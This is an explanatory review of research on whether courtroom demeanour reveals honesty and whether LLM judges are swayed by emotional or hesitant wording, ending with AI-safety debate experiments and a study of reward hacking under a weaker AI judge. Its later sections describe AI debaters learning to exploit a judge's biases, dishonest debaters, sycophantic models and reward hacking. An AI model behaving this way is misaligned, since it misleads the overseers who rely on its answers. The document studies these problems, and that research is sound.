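People do respond to a general look of honesty. The psychologist Timothy Levine chose recorded interviews with honest-looking and dishonest-looking speakers, with both truth-tellers and liars in each group. As Leggatt reports, observers were typically right 70% to 80% of the time when speakers' appearance matched their honesty, and 30% to 40% of the time when it did not. Experienced US government agents did worst with honest-looking liars, who fooled them 85% of the time.

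Levine picked these speakers for their manner, so his experiments cannot show how common each kind is. But if half of all speakers seemed honest when lying or dishonest when telling the truth, overall accuracy would be about 55%, close to Bond and DePaulo's figure. People could then rely heavily on manner and still do only slightly better than chance.

In *A few transparent liars* (2010), Levine adds that some people lie so badly that they usually give themselves away, while for most people looking honest is unrelated to being honest. This could explain the average. Suppose 13 of every 100 liars are obvious and get caught, and observers believe 61% of everyone else, honest or not. Observers will then be right about 61% of true statements and 47% of false ones, almost exactly as in the meta-analysis.

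If that is right, the ratio of 1.2 averages a few strong signs with many worthless ones. A juror could reasonably give weight to a witness's visible loss of composure when a lawyer produces a document the witness has denied signing, but she should give almost none to the ordinary impression that someone "seemed honest".

### Genuine and fabricated remorse

Remorse might be easier to check than honesty in general, because someone faking it has to produce an emotion as well as a story. Ten Brinke and colleagues (2012) filmed 31 Canadian undergraduates describing things they had actually done wrong, with either genuine or fabricated remorse. According to UBC Okanagan, where ten Brinke was studying, the researchers coded which emotions appeared, how long each lasted and in what order they came.

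Students who faked remorse showed a wider range of emotions than sincere students. They more often went straight from a negative expression to another emotion, without returning to a neutral face first. They also hesitated more as they spoke.

These differences suggest that manner contains some information about remorse, but they don't show that a juror could use it. The researchers examined nearly 300,000 frames of video, while a juror sees a defendant's face once, from across a room. A difference between group averages also doesn't establish how often anyone would judge a particular person correctly. A defendant who has rehearsed with a lawyer may show fewer of these signs than a student, while a frightened one may hesitate no matter how sorry he is.

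### Why a useful sign can stop working

Even if a display starts out as good evidence, imitation can destroy its value. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of people with true claims cry when they testify, but at first only 20% of people with false claims do. Jurors who know this and start at even odds should believe 75% of the claimants who cry and 33% of those who stay calm. Crying therefore raises a claimant's chance of being believed by 42 points.

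People with false claims now have a reason to learn to cry. If each point of belief is worth $100 to them and learning to cry convincingly costs $500, they profit from learning when tears add more than 5 points. The table shows what happens as more of them learn and jurors adjust.

| False claimants who cry | Justified belief after tears | Justified belief after calm | Gain from crying |
|---|---|---|---|
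| 20% | 75% | 33% | 42 points |
| 40% | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 55% | 52% | 47% | 5 points |
| 60% | 50% | 50% | None |

In this example, the more it costs liars to learn to cry, the more useful tears are as evidence. Liars stop learning when about 55% of them cry, because the gain then only just covers the cost. If learning cost $2,000 instead, they would stop at 40%, and tears would remain useful evidence. If it cost nothing, they would continue until tears were useless as evidence.

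A display can be evidence of honesty if liars stand to lose more by it than honest people do. An expensive suit costs honest and dishonest witnesses the same, so it only separates rich witnesses from poor ones. A claimant who offers to open all her bank records loses little if her story is true and may lose the case if it is false. A display can also be useful evidence if someone can check what it implies. A court can confirm that the accountant stands to lose his licence, but not that his sigh is genuine.

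The example assumes that jurors know how many false claimants cry. Real jurors rarely find out who lied, so they may go on trusting tears long after imitation has made them no longer a sign of honesty. Liars would then have even more reason to cry, and jurors would be less likely to believe honest people who stay calm.

There is some evidence that imitation happens. Wellborn notes that lawyers often coach witnesses on demeanour, though he found no research on whether this makes lies harder to detect. Spottswood (2011), in *Live Hearings and Paper Trials*, goes further and says liars use demeanour to seem more credible. In experiments that Bond and DePaulo combined, planned lies were slightly harder to detect than spontaneous ones, and planned statements seemed slightly more honest. Levine found that looking honest has little to do with being honest, which we would expect if the argument is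 right, but also if the two had never been connected.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that people can change how honest they look. Levine's speakers differed greatly in how honest they seemed, and wanting to be believed often made speakers look less honest. But a lawyer with several possible witnesses can call the most honest-looking one without any of them having to act.

### When emotion is part of the question

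Sometimes a court has to decide something about emotion itself, such as how much compensation a woman should receive for her suffering or whether an offender is sorry enough to deserve a shorter sentence. Displays of emotion are then relevant, but they can be unreliable because both people have a motive to exaggerate. Deciding whether the emotion is real is close to the task that people perform so badly in experiments. A judge will often learn more from what the woman's doctor recorded before the lawsuit, or from whether the offender tried to repay his victim before the police found him.

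Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr give reasons to keep defendants visible that don't depend on detecting lies. Being seen can protect a defendant's dignity, and looking at him can help jurors take seriously what they are about to do to him. His appearance may also settle whether he is the man on a recording or was strong enough to commit the crime.

They object when jurors use a defendant's demeanour to decide whether he looks like a criminal, because racial and cultural bias can easily influence that judgment. Under their proposal, courts would presume that a defendant's demeanour is prejudicial, and prosecutors would have to justify each use of it. Judges would also tell jurors that demeanour is not evidence, although experiments on instructions about complainants' distress have had mixed results. The presumption would restrain prosecutors, but jurors would still see the defendant every day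 of the trial.

### Covered faces and remote hearings

Courts have had to decide what they lose when they cannot see a witness's face. In *R v NS* (2012), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a complainant in a sexual assault case who wore a niqab, a veil that leaves only the eyes visible. The majority held that a court may order a witness to remove it if her evidence is important and her credibility is in dispute. A US federal appeal court reached a more permissive result in an opinion published by Justia. It let a manslaughter conviction stand although a principal witness had testified in dark sunglasses, but it was deciding only whether the state courts had applied established law unreasonably.

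After the Canadian case, Leach and colleagues (2016) tested whether veils make lies harder to detect, using studies in Canada, Britain and the Netherlands. Observers were slightly more accurate when the speakers wore niqabs. Leggatt acknowledges criticism of the study's methods and concludes only that a niqab does not impair lie detection. He also cites a Polish experiment in which blind participants judged honesty about as well as sighted ones. Both results fit the meta-analysis, in which hearing a speaker was about as useful as seeing and hearing him.

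Remote hearings may change how the witness behaves as well as what the judge sees. In a 2020 child-care case reported in the New Law Journal, Mrs Justice Lieven said that the pressure of a courtroom might push a witness towards the truth, but that a witness at home might be less intimidated and more open. She found no empirical evidence to settle the matter.

In a 1978 experiment by Miller and Fontes, which Wellborn summarises, people who watched speakers live were no better at detecting lies than people who watched them on video. But the speakers were the same in every version, so the experiment could not show whether speaking from home makes anyone more honest.

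### Replacing live testimony with transcripts

If watching witnesses adds so little, courts could decide more cases from transcripts. Spottswood argues that live testimony is more likely to deceive judges than a written record. Some of the older experiments in Wellborn support him. In one from 1968, people who read or listened to interviews with students correctly judged whether a student had altered an exam 77% of the time, compared with 58% for people who watched. However, the students were only acting. In a 1979 experiment with real lies, 719 observers were about 63% accurate on factual questions from a transcript and 64% from full video with sound.

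Bond and DePaulo's pooled results also show no reliable difference, so transcripts seem to be about as good as live testimony for detecting lies. This weakens the usual argument for appellate deference, because appeal judges who read the transcript lose little by not having seen the witness. They may have other reasons to defer, such as the cost of deciding every case twice.

Transcripts hide a witness's race, looks and clothes, unless the words reveal them. But in the few experiments that directly compared transcripts with video with sound, people found statements less truthful in transcripts. Jurors who read the testimony in a rape trial instead of watching it might therefore be more sceptical of every complainant, calm or distressed. A transcript that notes where a complainant sobbed could also preserve the advantage of distress, because reading a description of distress influences people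 about as much as seeing it.

A written record can also lose part of the argument. Readers can't hear which word a witness stressed or ask him to explain a confusing answer. If the record consists of sworn statements drafted by lawyers, readers also lose the chance to see a badly prepared witness contradict himself under cross-examination. Spottswood adds that people may feel a paper process is less fair and less respectful of their dignity, and that courts depend on the public seeing them as legitimate. For civil cases, he recommends live hearings early on, before witnesses have had much time to prepare, and more trials on paper at the end.

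### Requiring reasons before a verdict

Courts could instead keep live testimony and require judges or jurors to write down their reasons before they decide. A juror who has to explain why she believes the accountant may look for a matching bank record and notice that her only reason is his pained expression. This would probably help least when there is no such record. *Handle with care*, an article on jury deliberation, suggests that jurors may then rely more on how witnesses give their evidence.

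Written reasons can also expose reliance on demeanour. Leggatt compares two English judgments from July 2022, each about a father who might have injured his baby. One judge reminded herself that demeanour is an unsafe guide, while the other gave weight to her impression that the father was "wholly believable". An appeal court can at least see and question the second judge's reasoning, which it could not do with a jury's unexplained verdict.

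People may not know why they believe someone. In a 1967 study by Maier and Janzen that Wellborn cites, participants judged honesty somewhat better than chance, but the more accurate participants gave the same kinds of reasons as the less accurate ones. The American judges in the war crimes experiment likewise wrote about law and policy, though the defendant's character seemed to influence their decisions. If appeal courts criticised references to demeanour, judges might simply stop mentioning it.

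A strict requirement would also exclude accurate impressions that jurors cannot put into words, though research on lie detection suggests there are few of these. The loss of mercy may matter more. Jurors sometimes acquit a defendant who is legally guilty because, having watched him throughout the trial, they think he does not deserve punishment, which would be harder if they had to give a legal reason.

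## Language models as judges of emotional argument

A transcript leaves out the speaker's face and voice, so the speaker's manner can affect a large language model (LLM) reading it only through wording. Researchers call the model an LLM judge when they use it to score answers or choose between arguments. Such judges are convenient to test because an experimenter can give a model the same case in emotional and in plain wording, starting afresh each time so that the first reading cannot influence the second. Writing two versions that differ only in emotion is harder.

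### Rewriting arguments to change their emotion

In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, Chen and Eger (2025) started with 250 pairs of arguments, 50 from each of five collections in English or German. Both arguments in a pair took the same side of the same question, but one was emotional and the other plain. They had GPT-4o rewrite the emotional argument to make it calmer and the plain one to make it more emotional, with instructions to keep the meaning.

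Suppose two members of parliament support a ban on puppy smuggling. One describes a dying litter and the other quotes import figures. A reader says which speech is more convincing, then compares the figures speech with a calmer version of the litter speech. If she preferred the litter speech at first but now prefers the figures speech, Chen and Eger count this as emotion helping. She also compares the original litter speech with an emotional version of the figures speech, and then the two rewritten speeches with each other.

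Chen and Eger never had readers compare two versions of the same speech, because a reader who noticed that only the emotion differed might answer according to her beliefs about whether emotion *should* persuade people.

To check that GPT-4o had kept the content, three crowdworkers rated each of 50 rewritten arguments against its original. The average was 4.5 out of 5, where 5 meant identical content in a different style and 4 meant the same claims with minor differences, so some rewrites changed small details. Readers' ratings also confirmed that the rewriting changed the emotion readers felt. Chen and Eger wanted to vary this, not the emotion the author displayed.

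Readers' rankings stayed the same in roughly 54% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the collection. In the three collections of parliamentary speeches, emotion helped more often than it hurt, by an average of 8 percentage points. In arguments from an online debating site, it helped and hurt about equally often. In a German collection about health, law, finance and politics, it hurt in 30% of comparisons and helped in 14%. Chen and Eger suggest that those topics often call for factual evidence, which would leave less room for emotion.

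Emotion may explain less of these differences than it seems to, because people asked to rank the same two arguments again don't always give the same answer. Chen and Eger count any change in ranking, even a random one, as emotion helping if the reader first preferred the emotional argument, and as emotion hurting if she first preferred the plain one. Suppose 70 of 100 readers prefer the plain argument at first, and 40% of all readers change their ranking at random. Emotion will seem to have hurt in 28 cases and helped in 12, close to the German result, even though it had no effect.

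The study had no control group to rank pairs that GPT-4o had reworded without changing the emotion. The safest conclusion is that fewer than half of the rankings changed after GPT-4o rewrote the emotion, and that some of those would have changed even if the emotion had stayed the same.

### How closely models matched people

Chen and Eger gave the same comparisons to 11 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They asked each model five times and used the majority answer. The models' rankings stayed the same in about 48% to 68% of comparisons, and emotion helped more often than it hurt for all but one model. These overall rates were similar to those for people.

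The models were much worse at predicting which argument people would prefer, or whether emotion would help in a particular case. Chen and Eger scored the predictions with F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Guessing among the three possible answers would score about 0.33, and the models scored between 0.32 and 0.49 even with each model's best prompt. A model can change its answers as often as people do, but on different arguments. People were also hard to predict because they disagreed with one another. All the readers of a pair gave the same answer at most 16% of the time.

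The prompt could also change how a model responded to emotion. One of the three prompts included a sample answer that mentioned a logical fallacy. With that prompt, emotion hurt more often than it helped for GPT-3.5 and the smallest Qwen model, perhaps because they treated emotional wording as a fallacy. Developers have since replaced all 11 models with newer ones, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current LLM judges.

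### Adding a feeling to the same act

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, made a much smaller change to the text. They added a phrase like "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse" to descriptions of everyday acts whose morality people dispute, such as buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one. Seven models rated each act's acceptability from 1 to 7, with and without the added phrase. Four people did the same for 100 of the 4,678 acts. The table shows the average change in rating for four of the models and for the people.

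| Judge | Change with a positive emotion | Change with a negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 |

The smaller models generally changed their ratings more. Saim and Jiang conclude that models overreact to emotion in a way that people do not, but four people are too few to show how people in general respond. One of the four lowered the ratings by 0.26 on average after a negative emotion, while another raised them by 0.85. GPT-5.1's average changes were also no larger than the people's, but its changes for individual acts had a standard deviation of about 0.8, so larger changes in both directions partly cancelled out in the averages.

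Some of the added phrases may also have changed the act being judged. "Out of anger, I cut my daughter off from the internet" gives a motive, and a parent who acts from anger may deserve more blame than one who acts from worry. Adding remorse raised the judged acceptability of acts on average, even though remorse is a negative emotion. A judge could reasonably think better of someone who regrets an act, but later regret does not make the act itself more acceptable.

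Saim and Jiang's other experiment gives clearer evidence of error because its questions had accepted answers. It used groups of similar claims, some reasonable and some not. For example, one claim said a woman was justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it was their anniversary, and another said she was justified because she had cheated on him. Adding the same emotion to every claim in a group should not make the unreasonable ones look better than the reasonable ones. With negative emotions, Llama-3.1-8B rated the unreasonable claims higher in 20% of the groups, but GPT-5.1 did so in only 3%.

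### Hesitant answers

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" can also affect an LLM judge. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports a test in which five models marked answers to factual questions after researchers added words of doubt or confidence to the answers. The models had the correct answer for comparison, so they didn't need to rely on how sure the writer sounded.

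Llama-3-8B accepted 95% of the correct answers GPT-4 had written when they kept their original wording, 90% when an expression of confidence was added, and only 48% when a hedge was added. The larger Llama-3-70B was much less sensitive to hedging, which lowered its acceptance rate from 95% to 92%. Human judges in the same study showed no such bias.

This is the closest test of displayed reluctance on LLM judges, but it tests doubt, which is different from reluctance. An accountant who says "I wish I didn't have to tell you this, but he took the money" shows reluctance but no doubt. An experimenter could add sentences like this to test whether a model rates reluctant witnesses as more credible or misclassifies their reluctance as uncertainty.

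### Simulated jurors

Wu's benchmark, JuryBench, has models act as jurors in criminal cases. GPT-5.4 generated 500 cases with disputed facts, and a practising lawyer reviewed them and sent 67 back for revision. Each case has two possible defendants, one who fits a social stereotype and one who contradicts it. GPT-5.4 also wrote 12 juror profiles ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal.

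Twenty models each played all 12 jurors and judged every defendant both with and without a statement from the defendant. The statements were about 15 sentences long and could appeal for sympathy, justify the defendant's conduct, express remorse or combine these. A legal expert rated the severity of each possible verdict from 0 (not guilty) to 15 (the gravest crimes). The score with the statement minus the score without it shows how much harsher the statement made the verdict.

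Verdicts stayed the same in about 68% to 86% of comparisons, depending on the model. Fifteen of the 20 models became harsher on average, and five became more lenient. This table shows the results for six of the models.

| Model | More lenient | Harsher | Unchanged | Average change in severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 5% | 80% | −0.55 |
| Grok-4.3 | 19% | 12% | 69% | −0.31 |
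| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 7% | 86% | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 9% | 82% | +0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% | 14% | 78% | +0.39 |
| Qwen3 | 11% | 19% | 70% | +0.59 |

The average changes are small on a 15-point scale, but they combine many unchanged verdicts with a few large jumps, such as from not guilty to manslaughter. Some jumps may be random. GPT-5.5 became harsher about as often as it became more lenient, which could mean that the statements had opposite effects in different cases, or that it would have changed some verdicts if it had read the same case again. Wu could separate these explanations by having each model judge each case twice without a statement.

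The number of decisions is also unclear. Twenty models, 12 jurors, two defendants and two conditions make 960 decisions per case, or 480,000 for 500 cases, but Wu reports 432,000. The difference of 48,000 equals the number of decisions from two models or 50 cases. This probably does not change the overall pattern, but anyone reusing the percentages would need to know which decisions they cover.

Wu relates the high share of unchanged verdicts to research suggesting that most jurors make up their minds early in a trial. But each model judged the case with the statement in a separate run, so no earlier opinion could carry over. The statement may have mattered less than the evidence.

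### Why JuryBench does not isolate tone

The statements add claims as well as emotion. In one case, a woman on trial for fatally stabbing her partner tells the jurors that she was terrified and is devastated by his death, but also that he came at her with a bottle. If that is true, she may have acted in self-defence, and a juror who becomes more lenient could be responding to that claim rather than to her terror. In another case, a Gemini 3 Flash juror changed its verdict to not guilty after a defendant said she had concealed a murder weapon to protect her family from retaliation.

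A defendant's statement can also help the prosecution. One Claude Sonnet 4.6 juror convicted a defendant it had earlier acquitted, and cited inconsistencies in the statement as a reason. Such inconsistencies are an ordinary reason to doubt a witness, regardless of tone. The instructions may also have increased the statements' influence by telling the models to "especially consider the speech from the defendant" and adding that it might affect judgments of credibility, remorse and intent.

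Wu tried to separate these influences statistically. The lawyer rated each statement from 1 to 5 for emotional power and for remorse, and Wu tested whether the ratings predicted changes in severity. More emotional statements went with more lenient verdicts for a modest majority of models. Remorse made no clear difference for about half of the models, while some of the rest were more lenient toward remorseful statements and others were harsher.

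These are correlations, and they may partly reflect the strength of the case, since a woman with a good claim of self-defence has a more moving story to tell than a man caught taking bribes. The results also depend on the method. When Wu added terms for combinations of emotion, remorse and the juror's politics, the separate terms for emotion and remorse mostly pointed towards harsher verdicts, while their combination pointed towards leniency. The separate term for emotion then describes a statement with a remorse score of zero, but the lawyer's scale started at one, so no statement in the study fits that description.

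The match between the defendant's background and the juror's politics predicted leniency more consistently than emotion or remorse did. In Wu's example, a juror simulated by GPT-5 Mini cited being a mother to explain her compassion for a defendant who feared for her baby. This effect comes from who the defendant is rather than from her tone, as in the experiments on sympathetic parties and real judges.

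Wu also asked 12 American lay people to judge 25 of the cases before and after reading the statement. They left 70% of their verdicts unchanged and became harsher by 0.29 points on average, often because they took remorse as evidence of guilt. On the same cases, the models ranged from 0.50 points more lenient to 0.92 points harsher. Grok-4.3 became harsher on these 25 cases but more lenient over the full set, so 25 cases are too few for a reliable comparison.

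According to Wu, some lawyers have begun to rehearse trials before simulated juries. These results suggest that the lessons they draw could depend on which model they use. Rehearsals with Gemini 3 Flash would tend to favor having a defendant make a statement, while rehearsals with Qwen3 would tend to favor silence. To test the effect of the defendant's tone, a lawyer would have to vary it while keeping the claims the same.

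### Legal content and rhetorical form

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied how much the quality of advocacy matters to an LLM judge. They used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland that had divided the original judges, so that a competent lawyer could defend either result. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of each appeal. Twenty LLM judges, some the same model with different reasoning settings, read opposing arguments by two different advocates and chose a winner.

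Each advocate argued for either side at random, so a judge unaffected by the quality of the advocacy should have let each one win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from half as follows:

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won against the other, and n is the number of cases they argued. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases, p₂ is 50/200, or 0.25. Each judge's average p₂ across all pairs of advocates was between 0.08 and 0.20, so the better advocate typically won 58% to 70% of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and about 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

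A better advocate might find better legal points or present the same points more skilfully. To test how much the points mattered, Suttle and Lillis had two of the advocates, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, each argue against a copy of itself before four judges. Only one copy received a summary of the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight pairings of advocate and judge, with win rates between 51% and 68%.

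Content therefore seems to have mattered, but the effect was mostly small, and only one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own. If the pairings were independent and the summary made no difference, the informed copy would have a 1 in 256 chance of winning all eight. But the pairings used the same two advocates and the same 15 appeals, so winning all eight is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The summary helped GPT-4o more than GPT-5.1, which would make sense if GPT-5.1, the stronger advocate, had already found many of the points itself.

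Skill in presentation may explain much of the rest. When Suttle and Lillis gave all four advocates the summaries, the stronger ones kept most of their advantage. The advantage fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but not by a statistically significant amount for any of them. Suttle and Lillis did not vary emotion, so this does not show that the judges were responding to it. An advocate can also win by choosing the best point to emphasise or by explaining a statute clearly, both of which improve the argument.

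Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments but agreed too rarely to provide a clear standard for comparison. They agreed on the more persuasive argument in 100 pairs, when guessing would have produced about 90 agreements. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the LLM judges did. The LLM judges also consistently rated GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither graduate did. The LLM judges may have been responding to something that the graduates considered unimportant.

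### Judges that only look impartial

Better advocacy had less effect on GPT-5-nano, at its lowest reasoning setting, than on any other judge. This seems to be because it could not distinguish better arguments from worse ones. Its decision changed in 58% of cases when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the two parties and their arguments, and it abandoned its original answer 82% of the time when it read an argument for only one side.

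By contrast, reversing the order changed 11% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's decisions, and a one-sided argument changed its answer in only 7% to 11% of cases. Better advocates had little more influence on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro than on GPT-5-nano, but in the Gemini models this weak influence probably reflects more stable judgments about the law.

If tears do not change a model's average verdict, the model may be ignoring them or choosing almost at random. A factorial experiment, which varies emotional wording and argument strength independently, would distinguish the two, because a model that weighs arguments should still favor the strong script over the weak one. The experimenter should also show every case in both orders, since a bias toward whichever side comes last could easily be larger than the effect of emotion.

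### Fixed rules and requests for advice

Emotional wording seems to matter less when a rule or a correct answer settles the question. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports that emotional framing affected models' rule-bound decisions roughly 100 times less than researchers typically report for people in similar settings. The human figures come from other studies, whose participants did not necessarily face the same decisions. A simple instruction to override the rule reversed the decisions of seven out of eight models, so they were not robust in general.

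The war crimes appeal fits this pattern, since GPT-4o followed the precedent and was not swayed by the sympathetic general. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that appeals for pity had little or mixed effect on models grading mathematics.

Models seem more easily swayed when the person asking for their opinion is upset. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) describes conversations in which users asked six commercial models about premature decisions. The facts were the same in each version, but some users expressed distress. In one set of ratings, distress raised the average strength of the models' endorsement from 27.9 to 41.8. The effect ranged from an increase of more than 20 points for a Gemini Pro model to no significant change for a Claude Opus model.

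Distress doesn't make a premature decision any wiser, though a friend might also soften her advice to someone who is upset. The models may have been showing sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, more than responding to the emotion. Suttle and Lillis found a similar effect without any emotion. Their Claude judges changed their answers in 11% to 44% of cases when they read an opposing argument on its own, but in 55% to 88% when the same argument came as a reply to the judge's own earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy and argue that having opposing advocates largely removes it because the judge has no single user to agree with. If distress works in the same way, it should have less influence on a model that hears from two equally upset people who want opposite answers.

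## AI debates before a weaker judge

Debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Here too, a judge hears two advocates, both AI systems, argue for opposing answers and then picks the winner. The judge can be a person or a language model, but is less capable or less informed than the debaters. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer, right or wrong, while the judge asks it questions.

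### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, and both improve by debating each other many times.

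The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, honest debaters will tend to win, and training will make the systems more honest. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

An example adapted from their paper shows why a lie might be easy to refute. Suppose two systems disagree about how much money left the firm's bank account in 1,024 transfers, more than the judge has time to add up. The honest system asks the other for separate totals for the first 512 transfers and the last 512. If the overall total is false, at least one of these must be false too, and the honest system says which. After ten steps like this, they are arguing about a single transfer, and the judge can check it against one line of the bank statement.

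Irving and colleagues make this idea precise by treating the judge as a quick calculation, H. A judge who checks one proposed answer can settle questions of the form "is there an x that H accepts?" With an opponent, the question becomes:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

This means that for the question q, there is an opening statement x that wins against every reply y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "every". With perfect play and enough turns, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, objected that the honest side might need impossibly many steps, and designed versions in which a manageable number is enough.

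The 2018 proof shows that a suitable judge H exists for each problem, such as one that only checks the last step. It does not cover a judge who responds to a debater's manner. If H is a person who finds sorrowful statements more believable, debaters who play perfectly will choose the statements that persuade that person, and the winning answer may be false.

The paper's one machine-learning experiment avoided this problem. The judge was an image classifier that was given six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. The debaters could only reveal real pixels, so they could not use tone of voice or emotional wording.

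### Why training makes manner a problem

Training makes an AI system more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If judges favour a hurt or reluctant tone, debaters will learn to use one, even if nobody intended them to. Because the tone is very easy to learn, it would soon stop being evidence of honesty, as happens with crying when claimants learn to do it.

If manner helps weak cases more than strong ones, honest debaters lose part of their advantage even when both sides learn the same tone and use it equally. In the hypothetical experiment with a strong and a weak script, the strong script's lead would shrink from 30 points to 18 if both speakers cried.

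Irving and colleagues worried that a judge might side with a debater whose misleading point had been exposed, because another of its misleading points was "emotionally convincing". Under their rules, exposing one such point can be enough to win, even if the opponent has made several others. The researchers suggest telling judges to punish misleading behaviour that the other debater exposes. This should work better against false claims than against tone, because it is easier for a debater to show that a figure is wrong than that a sad phrase has influenced the judge.

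Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that researchers should find out how well people judge debates before relying on debate. They expected that debate would help a good enough judge reach answers she could not have found alone, but that a poor judge would train debaters to exploit her biases. They did not know whether most people are good enough judges.

One of their questions was whether people judge calm, factual debates better than debates designed to stir strong emotions. They allowed that the answer could be the opposite of what most people expect. The 2018 paper gives some reason for this caution, citing an experiment in which strong negative emotions made people less likely to judge an argument by whether they already agreed with its conclusion.

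AI systems could not yet argue well in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed using human debaters, one of them assigned to lie. This can make debate look better than it is, because people may lie badly or give themselves away through their tone of voice, eyes or response time, none of which would expose an AI. Showing judges a finished transcript removes most of these signs but leaves emotional wording.

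Judges can also make mistakes for reasons unrelated to a debater's manner. In an informal trial that Irving and Askell describe, a lay judge picked the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question, which the honest debater never noticed. They let the judge ask questions throughout the next debate, and everyone who judged that debate picked the honest side.

### Debates before human judges

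Early experiments with human judges had conflicting results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes two that used the same set of questions about short stories. Debate did not make judges more accurate in the first, from 2022, but it did in the second, from 2023. Judges in the second experiment could not read the story at all, could question the debaters, and decided when the debate ended. Any of these differences might explain the result.

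In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate helps people who already have strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged whether claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and had sources to cite. Each person judged several claims, for a total of 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

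In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They collected 507 decisions from people in five experiments, including one on debate and one on consultancy. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate, in three turns of up to 100 words per side. The table shows how often the judges were right before and after.

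| Experiment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Carro's experiment found the larger gain, but that gain is less certain. The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates, and that 38 were right beforehand and 53 afterwards. If all 92 had ignored the debate and guessed at random, about 46 would have been right, so roughly half of the improvement could come from an unusually low starting point. Random guessing would also produce 53 or more correct answers about 9% of the time.

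Rahman's judges started well above chance and still improved, which is better evidence that debate helped them. Debate was clearly better than consultancy only for judges with mainstream views, whose accuracy rose by 7 points with debate and fell by about 7 with consultancy. Sceptics improved in both formats, and the difference between the two formats could be due to chance.

A single AI consultant can also talk people out of a correct answer. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, 51% of people who started with the true answer changed their minds when the consultant argued for the false one. When it argued for the true answer to people who had started with the false one, 75% changed their minds. True answers therefore had some advantage even without an opposing debater.

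Neither study varied emotional display. Rahman and colleagues had two language models identify the persuasion strategies in their transcripts, and both models found the use of conflicting evidence in about two-thirds of the debates. Appeals to empathy, attempts to build rapport and personal stories were rare. Because the judges encountered little emotion, their improvement does not show that they would ignore it.

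An experimenter could test this by rewriting each debate in four versions, with emotional wording from both sides, neither side, only the honest side, or only the dishonest side. Comparing the last two versions would show whether judges respond to emotion. Training would probably lead both sides to use emotional wording, and comparing the first two versions would show whether that makes judges' decisions less accurate.

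### Weaker models as judges

People are too slow and expensive to judge every debate that training requires, so a language model would have to judge most of them. Carro and colleagues found that debate did not consistently help such judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though chance could explain the drop. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

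Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. Most of the models probably knew the right answers from their training data, so an honest debater had little to add, while a dishonest one could still raise doubts. This might also explain why the results differ from those of some earlier studies, in which the debaters could read a text that the judge could not.

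These experiments used models that had not been trained to win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied the effects of training that rewards winning. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with the approval of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the only reward. The weaker model stayed fixed during training. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

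In one version, the judge saw only the proposed solution. In the other, the same model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each problem. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

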